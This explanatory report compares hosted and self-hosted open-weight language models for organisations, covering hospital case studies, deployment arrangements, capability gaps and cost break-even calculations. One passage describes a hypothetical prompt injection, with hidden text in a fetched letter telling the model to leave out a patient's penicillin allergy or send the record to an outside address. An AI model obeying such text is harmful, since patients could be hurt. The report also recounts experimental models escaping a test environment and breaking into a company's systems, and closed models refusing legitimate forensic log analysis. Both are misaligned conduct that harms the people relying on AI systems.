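# Capability versus containment: how organisations choose between stronger hosted AI models and weaker ones they can control

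## Ways to deploy a model and the kinds of control each gives

A large language model is a program that learns from very large collections of writing to answer questions, summarise documents and draft text. An organisation can rent access to a model on someone else's computers, or get a copy of a model and run it itself. The strongest models are only available to rent, so keeping a model in-house usually means accepting a weaker one. Organisations differ in how they weigh that loss against the control they gain.

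Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, chose to run a model on its own hardware. Emergency physicians there were spending about 20 minutes reading each patient's file before a consultation, and doctors wanted an assistant inside the record system that could find and summarise the relevant information. The hospital spent $400,000 on a server with eight Nvidia graphics processors and installed Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe the system in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*. When a doctor types a question, the software gathers the patient's age, allergies, chronic conditions and medications, along with up to 20 documents from the hospital's own files and the ten most recent from the Brussels health network, and sends them to the model. The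 system has no internet access except to search the hospital's internal procedures and guidelines, which are stored in a private section of Microsoft's Azure cloud. That search sends a numerical encoding of the query to Azure. Over five months, 1,028 people used the assistant.

By contrast, Duke University Health System in North Carolina rents the models for a tool that does much the same job. Its own staff built the tool, called Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of its use at the prices of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. Before Duke opened Scout to the whole system, its security office spent four months reviewing, among other things, whether protected information could leave Duke or cross from one patient's record to another's. Testers tried to pull data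 across patients and failed. In eleven months, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks. Neither hospital tried the other's arrangement on its own records, so the two cases don't show which doctors got better summaries.

Duke uses a *hosted model*, which runs on servers controlled by its developer or the developer's cloud partner and which customers reach over a network. Saint-Luc uses an *open-weight model*, whose weights (the numbers that make it work) others can download and run, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. Saint-Luc is *self-hosting* the model, which means running it on hardware that the organisation owns or rents and administers itself. *Capability* here means how well and how reliably a model does the organisation's tasks, so a model that scores lower on general tests may do a narrow job just as well. *Containment* means limits on where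 a model runs, what data leaves the organisation and what the model can access.

### Seven arrangements

Several other arrangements lie between Duke's and Saint-Luc's. They differ in who holds the weights, who sees the data, who chooses the model version and who can switch it off.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the data | Who picks the version | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
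| Public API | The vendor | The vendor, which often keeps logs for a time | The customer, from versions the vendor still offers | The vendor |
| API with retention switched off | The vendor | The vendor while it produces the answer; for longer if its systems flag the content | The customer, from models the vendor allows on these terms | The vendor, which can also withdraw the terms |
| Regional hosting | The vendor | The vendor, with storage and sometimes processing in the named region | The customer, from the models on offer in that region | The vendor |
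| Dedicated instance in the customer's cloud | The cloud provider, or the customer under a licence | Usually the cloud provider and not the developer | The customer, within the contract | The cloud provider, or the developer through its terms |
| Open-weight model at a third-party host | The host, and anyone else who downloads them | The host | The customer, from the host's list or by changing host | The host, for its own service only |
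| Self-hosting | The organisation | The organisation's administrators | The organisation | The organisation, and the owner of any rented hardware |
| Machine with no outside connection | The organisation | People with access to the machine | The organisation, which carries in each update by hand | The organisation |

A public API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to the vendor's model and receive an answer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, rate it the fastest route to a working system, with almost no hardware to buy. OpenAI does not train its models on what API customers send unless they opt in, but by default it keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers can choose a dated version of a model but can use it only while the vendor keeps it running.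 According to Lu and colleagues, the large vendors often replace or retire versions within months to roughly a year.

Some customers can get the vendor to stop keeping logs. OpenAI grants this on application but may exclude particular models. Under the terms in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer, though it may keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. Even with retention off, the text is still exposed to the vendor, whose computers must process it to answer.

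Anthropic also leaves its strongest models out of this offer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that have at least 30 days of data retention by default on every platform, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for internal applications, which Anthropic may withdraw. From autumn 2026, the company plans to phase in a scheme that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until then, a customer who insists on zero retention and gets no exemption has to use a less capable Claude, so the trade-off between capability and containment arises even among one vendor's hosted models.

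With regional hosting, a vendor may also guarantee *data residency*, which means it will store data in a named location, process it there, or both. OpenAI offers ten regions. In the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, it can both store customers' content and run the model. In the other seven, which include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, it offers only storage and may process the text elsewhere. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Data residency* likewise gave customers separate settings for processing, which they could confine to the United States or leave global, and for storage, which was available only in the United States. *Data sovereignty* is a stronger condition, which requires that data be subject only to the law of the customer's own jurisdiction. A Tokyo hospital whose text OpenAI stores in Japan is still dealing with an American company under American law.

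Large organisations often rent general computing from a cloud provider already, and can have a vendor's model in the same environment. Lu and colleagues describe this as buying a dedicated instance or a licence to a trained model. They say it gives a more stable version than a public API and keeps sensitive data within a controlled environment. Who controls that environment depends on the contract. One of their examples is Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS keeps the weights in accounts that it runs and that the model's developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, and the customer does not hold the weights either. Customers can rule out data retention altogether for many models on Bedrock. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, however, AWS's *Data retention* says customers must agree that AWS may keep prompts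 and answers for up to 30 days and have people review them, without passing them to Anthropic. Product names are a poor guide to who processes the customer's data, since AWS does so on Bedrock but Anthropic does so on a separate offering called Claude Platform on AWS.

A *third-party host* is a company that runs open-weight models it did not train and sells access to them. The host sees the customer's text, but the model's developer does not have to. If the host drops the model or goes out of business, another host can run the same weights. Customers of a closed model do not have this option, because its developer keeps the weights to itself.

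With self-hosting, the organisation makes all four decisions itself and does the work that follows from them. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) built such a service at University Hospital Bonn. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, they warn that running a server locally does not in itself make it secure. The server depends on open-source components, ready-made software packages and code for loading the model, and a flaw or a wrong setting in any of them can leak data. Theirs runs DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open-weight model, on an internal network with no route to the outside. Firewall rules block outbound traffic, automated tests check the blocks, and the software shuts down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. During a one-week trial with 22 radiologists, the monitoring detected no outside connection. A week is short, but the hospital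 can rerun the tests after every update, and it now offers the service to more than 10,000 employees.

The hospital also now stores its doctors' chats, so it could read its employees' conversations, which a vendor no longer sees. Its data protection officer allowed the hospital to keep chats for at most 30 days, the same as OpenAI's default. The works council agreed on condition that the hospital collect no usage statistics to monitor employees.

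The strictest arrangement is a machine with no outside connection. Bonn's server comes close, though staff reach it over the hospital's internal network. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that several open models, working offline, used patients' files to answer clinical questions accurately. An isolated model can't retrieve current information, so someone has to bring in each new version of the model and each reference work. For outside sources that could leak data, such as full-text search engines, Saint-Luc keeps a selected copy on its own servers.

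### Custody and behaviour

All four questions in the table concern *control over custody*, the power to decide who holds the weights and the data, which version runs and who can switch the model off. *Control over behaviour* is the power to make a model do what its users tell it to do and nothing else. *Controllability* means both together, though an organisation can have either without the other.

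Suppose a letter that Saint-Luc's software fetches from the regional health network contains an instruction to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of any summary. The instruction is in white type on a white page, so the doctor cannot see it. The model receives the hospital's standing instructions, the doctor's question and the letter as one run of text. It cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey, so it may leave the allergy out. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*, and Lu and colleagues list it among the dangers that any working system needs safeguards against. The summary could kill the patient even though the hospital holds the weights, no data has left the building and nobody has tampered with the model version. Containment would still limit the damage if the hidden line told the model to send the record to an outside address, because a firewall like Bonn's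 should block the transfer.

Models can make harmful errors even when nobody attacks them. Of the 16 radiologists in the Bonn trial who had the model draft conclusions from their findings, three reported critical errors, meaning ones that could harm a patient if left uncorrected, and two of the three saw more than one. The Finnish tests also found clinically significant errors. At Duke, reviewers checked 187 statements by the hosted Scout and found nothing fabricated, but Scout was giving answers with citations to the record, a much more constrained task than drafting conclusions. The results therefore do not show that hosted models make fewer errors. Bonn's isolation worked as designed, but it had no bearing on whether the text was right.

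The opposite case is a hosted model that summarises records faithfully and ignores hidden instructions. The customer has the control it wants over the model's behaviour, but only until the vendor withdraws the model. Lu and colleagues warn governments that a vendor may change its prices, alter the system's performance or suspend the service without notice. Vendors also plan closures and announce them in advance, as OpenAI did before shutting down its Videos API, a service for generating video, on 24 September 2026. A customer that has spent months testing one model then has to start again with another, because good behaviour in the old model is no evidence about the new one.

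A vendor's safeguards can also limit a legitimate user's control over a model's behaviour. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. When Hugging Face's responders tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking, so the responders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan uses the episode to argue for open weights. His employer, Reflection, signed a public letter supporting them. The episode does show that a second model can be worth having when the first refuses. It is weaker evidence about control over behaviour in general, because a model that refuses less will also refuse fewer harmful requests.

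### Open weights without self-hosting

"Open" describes what a developer has released, not where the customer runs it. An open release may also include less than the term suggests. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open source AI, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that weights alone do not give people the access they need to use, study, share and modify a system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires. This hardly matters for custody, since the weights are enough to run the model, but it matters more to anyone who wants to find out why a model behaves as it does.

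A hospital can rent an open-weight model such as Qwen or DeepSeek by the request, just as it would rent a closed model, and much of the visible growth in open-weight use is of this kind. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many different models. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), open-weight models handled about 11 per cent of the text passing through it in April 2026 and 62 per cent on 22 August. These figures cover only one gateway, not the whole market, but such gateways send requests to companies that run models as a service, so the rise reflects organisations using open-weight models without running their own servers. Constellation Research hypothesises that enterprises will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, but it has no count of the models that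 organisations run on their own machines.

The developer survey that SlashData ran with Mozilla suggests why organisations use third-party hosts for open models. Some 51 per cent of developers who use open models have got them into production, against 63 per cent of those who use closed ones. Developers complained of deployment, maintenance, and the cost and management of infrastructure, and few blamed the quality of the models. A host takes over most of these burdens, but it can see the data. Kostanyan compares using closed models to renting and using open ones to owning. The comparison fits Saint-Luc well, but a customer of a third-party host is still renting, even though it can move the same model to another host.

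### Buying, building and the routes between

Lu and colleagues sort the ways of acquiring a model by how much a government does itself. It can *buy* access through a public API or a dedicated instance, or *build* a model by training one from scratch or training an open one further on local material. *Hybrid* routes fall in between. A government may license a vendor's base model and continue the training in its own secure environment, connect a purchased model to its own documents, or form a partnership that keeps the hardware in the country, as France and Germany announced with the European firms Mistral AI and SAP in November 2025. Cost and required skill rise with the degree of control.

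In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches an organisation's files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The archive stays in-house, but the passages are sent to wherever the model runs. Lu and colleagues therefore count the method as protecting sensitive data only when the model also runs inside the controlled environment. Scout and the Brussels assistant both use retrieval, but their models run in different places.

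The framework has no separate category for downloading a finished model and running it without further training, as Saint-Luc and Bonn did. The closest category is adapting an open model, which takes more work. This gap matters to anyone applying the framework below the level of a state, because a hospital or law firm will seldom train anything but may still want to hold the weights.

An organisation can revisit its choice of route. Lu and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as a change in a vendor's prices or a marked improvement in open models. Singapore's SEA-LION project, which some of them helped to run, changed its approach twice. The team trained its first models from scratch, partly because the licence for Meta's LLaMA-1, then the leading open model, ruled out commercial use. Once better licences appeared, the team switched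 to further training of other developers' open models, focusing on Southeast Asian languages, and went up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). For the fourth version, it reduced the size to 27 billion after feedback that organisations in the region preferred smaller models because they could afford to run them.

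## What a contained model costs in capability and money

The organisations that asked for a smaller SEA-LION gave up some capability to get a model they could afford to run. A simple inequality shows when such a trade is worth making. Take one task, such as summarising a patient's file. Let *v* be the value of a correct result, *q* the probability that the model produces one, *c* the cost of the attempt and *r* the expected loss per task from disclosure, interruption or misbehaviour. On average the organisation gains *vq* − *c* − *r* each time. With *h* for the hosted model and *s* for the contained one, the contained model is the better choice when

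*v*(*q*ₕ − *q*ₛ) < (*c*ₕ + *r*ₕ) − (*c*ₛ + *r*ₛ)

The left side is the value the organisation loses because the contained model fails more often, and the right side is how much that model reduces running costs and risk.

Suppose a correct summary is worth $20. The hosted model gets 90 per cent of summaries right at $0.60 each, and the contained model gets 85 per cent right at $0.20 each. The contained model's lower accuracy loses the organisation an average of $1.00 per summary, but its lower running cost saves $0.40. It is therefore the better choice only if it cuts the expected loss from leaks by more than $0.60 per summary, which is equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance of a $600,000 leak.

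The threshold is much higher for hard, valuable work. Suppose a change to a company's software is worth $1,000, and the stronger model succeeds 50 per cent of the time at $30 per attempt, while the weaker one succeeds 17 per cent of the time at $10. Using the weaker model loses an average of $330 in value per task and saves $20. Containment is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than $310 of expected loss per task, equivalent to a $310,000 loss about once in every thousand tasks.

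The inequality assumes that a failed task is worth nothing, but a summary that leaves out an allergy can be worse than no summary. If each failure causes a further loss *f*, the left side becomes (*v* + *f*)(*q*ₕ − *q*ₛ). With an *f* of $100, the threshold in the first example rises from $0.60 to $5.60. Cheap checking strengthens the case for the weaker model. If automated tests immediately show that code is wrong, the organisation can run the weaker model again, and two attempts at $0.20 still cost less than one at $0.60. Retrying only helps if the second attempt has a fair chance of success, and a model that lacks the necessary skill will probably fail again.

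Contained models carry risks of their own, such as prompt injection, so only the risk that containment removes counts as a benefit.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual measure of the gap is how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has today. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the top open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. A previous analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in 5 per cent of the samples that Epoch AI draws to reflect uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the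 open model's own score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes about seven months, so an organisation that chooses a contained model probably gives up closer to six months of progress than four.

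The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out the same month and has since taken the lead among closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Buyers who rule out Chinese models face a longer lag. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

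Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out, but it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. An organisation that keeps using the same model falls behind in the same way. In Epoch AI's data from May, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, the model Saint-Luc uses, scores 146 points, the newer open model Kimi K2.6 scores 152, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159. The 13-point gap between the first and last is about a year's progress.

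Forecasts that the gap will soon close have a poor record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's other general scale, the Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. He doubted the forecast, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed at just under five months throughout.

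The forecast had briefly looked right in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro, then available only through Moonshot's own service, scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Stronger closed models then came out, and by 4 December Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top ones by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of the index, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.

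Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed labs also hold back some of their best models, though this matters less to buyers, who can't rent an unreleased model. The relevant gap is smaller than the published one for some buyers. For a customer who insists on zero retention, for instance, the comparison is between a contained model and the Claude models available on those terms.

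Self-hosting widens the gap if the organisation cannot afford enough hardware for the best open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters at eight bits each, or roughly 2.8 terabytes. Four of Nvidia's B200 processors hold about 750 gigabytes, so the model needs about 16, which leaves little room for the text it is working on. Saint-Luc's server has eight processors. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison on the Intelligence Index, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 below.

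### Why the gap depends on the task

On some kinds of work, contained models perform about as well as hosted ones. In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came first when developers judged website code without knowing which model wrote it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests multi-step work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's closed model Sol scored 88.8.

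Closed models had a clearer lead in professional work such as reports and analyses, where Claude Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of Kimi K3 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A lead of that size means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. The difference was larger still when models had to find several facts scattered through a million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model from Google, scored 89 per cent, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. Vendors ran most of the tests in Mozilla's comparison, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences, but a 48-point gap is harder to dismiss. It would matter to a law firm with very long case files.

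In cybersecurity the lag is somewhat longer than average. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading open models four to seven months behind, with a slightly longer lag in extended exercises than in narrow tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. In September it found a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

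Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose every step of a task has to go right, and one model gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and the other 99 per cent.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99.5% per step | Success at 99% per step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 |
| 500 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 7.5 |

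The gap in success rate between the stronger and weaker models is negligible on a single step, large on a task of a hundred steps, and smaller again on tasks so long that both models nearly always fail. Real systems catch some of their own mistakes, so they do better on long tasks than they would if every mistake caused failure, but the same general pattern appears in test results.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. The horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model are adequate for tasks under eight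 hours and that neither is adequate for tasks over twelve.

Those limits come from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and newer models have raised them. "Will do" also overstates the reliability of a model that fails half the time on tasks at its limit. The ratio is more useful than the limits, and it depends on the pace of progress. If horizons doubled every four months, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long. The difference in the work the two models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant. However, Mozilla finds that the horizon of open models is doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would narrow the gap if it continued.

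Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes results from sudo L7, a particularly hard test of coding judgment. Its 60 tasks require a model to navigate unfamiliar systems, choose a design, spot hidden risks and recognise when working code should not be released. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1, which Kimi had narrowly beaten on the Intelligence Index in October, scored 32.2 per cent, nearly twice Kimi's score. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected Fable and Kimi to perform about equally.

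Renting a closed model does not guarantee a better result on such tasks. The best hosted model scored three times as high as the best-known open one, but Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1 per cent, about the same as Kimi, so a customer tied to Google would have gained nothing by renting it.

### Whether a model can be good enough

How much the gap matters depends on whether the value of a better model eventually levels off. Nathan Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects in early 2026 that it does not for people who work with *coding agents*, programs that use a model to write, run and correct software with little supervision. He thinks people who depend on these agents get visibly more done with a better model and will always pay for the best. He would pay $2,000 a month himself. Even if benchmark scores stopped rising, he expects closed labs to keep improving speed and efficiency,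 because they design the model, its surrounding software and the computing infrastructure together.

Lambert expects many companies to find an open model that performs well enough on a particular task, build a tool around it and leave it in place, since replacing it would mean paying the setup costs again. He thought many businesses already wanted to do this but found open models too weak on tasks unlike those they were trained on. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

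The inequality helps reconcile these views. If a hospital only wants summaries of patients' files, better models push both success rates towards 100 per cent and the left side shrinks towards zero, so even a small reduction in risk justifies the contained model. A software company that gives its agents harder work each time the models improve keeps moving to tasks on which the success rates are far apart, and those tasks are often worth more too. Lambert's argument for always buying the best model is therefore convincing for the software company but much less so for the hospital.

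An organisation that holds the weights can also improve the contained model by training it further on examples of its own work. Lambert expects the market for open models to grow as this becomes easier. If the adapted model succeeds more often than the hosted one, the left side of the inequality turns negative, and the contained model can be the better choice even if it costs more to run. But the organisation has to include the training in that cost, and repeat it if it moves to a newer model.

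### When self-hosting pays for itself

An open-weight model is not necessarily cheap to use. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes was the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models differ in how many tokens they produce. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model produced 150 million tokens in the Intelligence Index tests, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models, so a customer who compared only price lists would underestimate its cost.

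Self-hosting replaces most of the price per token with a fixed cost. Let *F* be the monthly cost of hardware, staff and space, *p* the hosted price per token, and *m* the cost of processing one more token on the organisation's own machine, which is mainly electricity. Each token processed in-house saves *p* − *m*, so self-hosting breaks even at a monthly volume of

*V* = *F* / (*p* − *m*)

Saint-Luc's $400,000 server costs about $8,300 a month if the hospital spreads the price over four years. If a hosted model cost $2 per million tokens and electricity for the server cost $0.20 per million, the hospital would have to process 4.6 billion tokens a month to break even. Another $10,000 a month for staff would raise that to 10.2 billion, and if the hosted price then fell to $1, it would rise to 22.9 billion. Only the server's price is a real figure, but the example shows how much the break-even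 volume depends on staffing and hosted prices. If the server cannot process that volume, self-hosting never pays for itself.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how many months a purchase takes to pay for itself. They compared nine open models with five commercial ones. For each pair, they worked out how much text the hardware could process during working hours and what the vendor would charge for the same amount. They then subtracted the cost of electricity and divided the price of the hardware by the result:

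months to break even = hardware price / (monthly vendor charge − monthly electricity)

The hardware takes between 0.3 and 69.3 months to pay for itself. The shortest time is for replacing Claude 4 Opus with EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that runs on a $2,000 graphics card. The longest is for replacing GPT-5 with Kimi K2, which runs on $240,000 of hardware. Qwen3-235B, on $60,000 of hardware, takes 4.3 months to pay for itself against Claude 4 Opus and 34 against GPT-5. The range is due as much to the vendors' prices as to the hardware, since Claude 4 Opus cost nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 for the same mix of input and output.

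All these figures assume that the organisation uses the hardware at full capacity throughout the working day. Pan and colleagues recommend the small models to firms that process fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but the graphics card running EXAONE could process 127 million a month. A firm processing 10 million would save about $70 a month at GPT-5's prices. It would need more than two years to recover the $2,000 it spent on hardware, compared with the study's estimate of about ten weeks.

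Pan and colleagues also leave staff costs out of the calculation, deferring them to future work. The most the $60,000 Qwen server can process in a month would cost about $1,800 at GPT-5's prices. If maintaining the server takes $1,800 worth of staff time a month, the purchase never pays for itself.

Hosted prices can also fall after an organisation has bought its hardware. Claude 4 Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, but Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. With the newer prices in the study's formula, the Qwen server takes 16 months to pay for itself instead of 4.3. By then the organisation would be comparing an ageing open model with a much stronger hosted one. The study's method is still useful if a buyer enters its own volume, salaries and current prices.

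### One developer's costs before and after a switch

Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, has published its actual bills in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026). The paper compares two 28-day periods of work by one of the company's software developers. In the first, which began on 11 May 2026, he used Anthropic's Claude Code with the hosted models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In the second, he used the open-source agent Opencode with GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2, running on the company's own Nvidia processors. To fit the model on four processors, the company used a version with most of its weights compressed to about four bits each.

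The developer produced a similar amount of code in both periods, 75,738 lines with Claude and 80,258 with GLM, but he had to repair much more of it in the second. Repairs made up 45.9 per cent of his commits (saved sets of changes) with Claude and 74.9 per cent with GLM. The difference held for small, medium and large changes. Repairs to faulty logic rose from 61 to 196, and the longest unbroken run of repairs rose from 18 commits to 58. The two models had scored much closer together on general tests, with GLM-5.2 at 51 on the Intelligence Index at the time and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56.

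It is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the model. The agent software changed at the same time, compression may have hurt performance, and the developer was Peng himself, who knew what he was testing. A simple rule identified repairs by words such as "fix" in commit descriptions, which left less room for his judgment, although he wrote the descriptions. Some repairs in the Claude period were to the company's testing equipment and unrelated to the model, so the true difference would be larger. The results are best read as one person's comparison of two complete working arrangements.

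The hosted bill depended heavily on *prompt caching*. A coding agent sends the whole conversation so far with every request, here about 480,000 tokens. Anthropic stores the repeated part and charges a tenth of the usual input price to read it again. The cache supplied 99.3 per cent of the input, which cut the bill from $77,059 to $8,785. Pan and colleagues do not allow for caching, so their method would greatly overstate the cost of a hosted model for this kind of work.

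Caching also makes the price per token misleading. Claude cost $0.57 per million tokens, while GLM cost $2.83 even when the developer paid for only a share of the hardware. The total bill for Claude was still higher because that arrangement processed 17 times as many tokens. Pegatron's server also had a cache, which supplied 86.4 per cent of the input. This saved processing time but did not reduce the bill, because the hardware cost in the study was calculated by the hour.

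Peng and colleagues price the four processors at $16 an hour, based on market rents. They charge the developer for 160 hours, a standard working month, if he shares the hardware with co-workers, and for all 672 hours in the period if the company reserves it for him. They then add the cost of time spent on repairs, counting 15 minutes for each at $35 an hour.

| Cost over 28 days | Hosted Claude | Self-hosted GLM, shared | Self-hosted GLM, reserved |
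|---|---|---|---|
| Model or hardware | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Electricity, staff and space | None | $893 | $893 |
| Repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

Self-hosting is 40 per cent cheaper on shared hardware and 44 per cent more expensive on reserved hardware. Under the inequality, shared hardware is the better choice even if the company places no value on the lower risk. To justify reserved hardware, the company would have to value the lower risk at more than $4,277 every 28 days.

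The result therefore depends on who pays for the hardware when the developer is not working. The 160 hours are an accounting convention, because his agents ran day and night. By the study's calculation, self-hosting stays cheaper as long as his share is below about 405 hours. His share could plausibly stay below that if his colleagues use the hardware at other times. If their agents also run all night, the company will need more processors, and each developer's share will approach the cost of a reserved machine.

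The study budgets about $30 per developer for technical support, assuming that one engineer paid $3,125 a month supports 100 developers. If a company had only ten developers, the same engineer would cost ten times as much per developer. Repair costs are low partly because they are based on Taiwanese wages. If repair work cost $100 an hour, the saving from shared hardware would fall from $3,915 to about $1,280. A discount of about 45 per cent on Anthropic's list prices, which large customers may be able to negotiate, would eliminate the saving.

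The study does not price a third option, renting GLM from a third-party host. At list prices of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the tokens the developer used in the second period would have cost about $1,280, even without a discount for caching. Pegatron's shared hardware and its upkeep cost $3,453. Most of the saving over Claude thus came from using a cheaper model and far fewer tokens. Running the model in-house reduced that saving by about $2,170, which the company paid to keep its code on its own network.

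An organisation can also send some tasks to the hosted model and keep the rest on the model it controls. Peng and colleagues simulated this with the 613 commits from both periods, using each model's rate of repairs for small, medium and large changes.

| Where the work goes | Total cost | Share of commits that are repairs |
|---|---|---|
| All to Claude | $11,419 | 49.1% |
| Large and medium changes to Claude | $9,890 | 57.9% |
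| Large changes to Claude | $8,412 | 64.6% |
| All to GLM | $7,388 | 73.4% |

No mixture was both cheaper than Claude and as reliable, because GLM needed more repairs on changes of every size. The simulation also assumes that the company's hardware costs fall in proportion to the work the hardware does. This may hold for a shared cluster, but a company with its own machine pays the same when the machine is idle, and would pay Anthropic as well. Dividing the work by difficulty also sends the largest changes to Claude, and these may well expose the most valuable code. An organisation that self-hosts for secrecy has to divide its work by sensitivity instead, so some of its hardest tasks will go to the weaker model.

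## What organisations choose, and what the data can show

Organisations used open-weight models far less in 2025 than they would have if only price and test scores mattered. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated this shortfall from records of what buyers used. Economists call such records evidence of *revealed preference*, which for AI models often differs from the *stated preference* buyers give in surveys.

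### Closed models' lead in 2025

The records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to more than 500 open and closed models through one account. It passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model, and makes its money from a 5.5 per cent markup. Developers can switch models easily there, so open models ought to do unusually well. Nagle and Yue collected daily token counts and prices from May to September 2025. They matched these to benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and LM Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

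Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens and accounted for about 96 per cent of the spending. They cost roughly six times as much per token as open models by one average and eight times as much by another ($1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23). Open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average time an open model took to match the leading closed one on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

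To see whether the remaining difference in scores could explain the difference in use, Nagle and Yue fitted an equation to each model's use in July 2025. In simplified form it is

log(*tokens*) = *a* + *b* log(*price*) + *c* (*scores*) + *d* (*open*)

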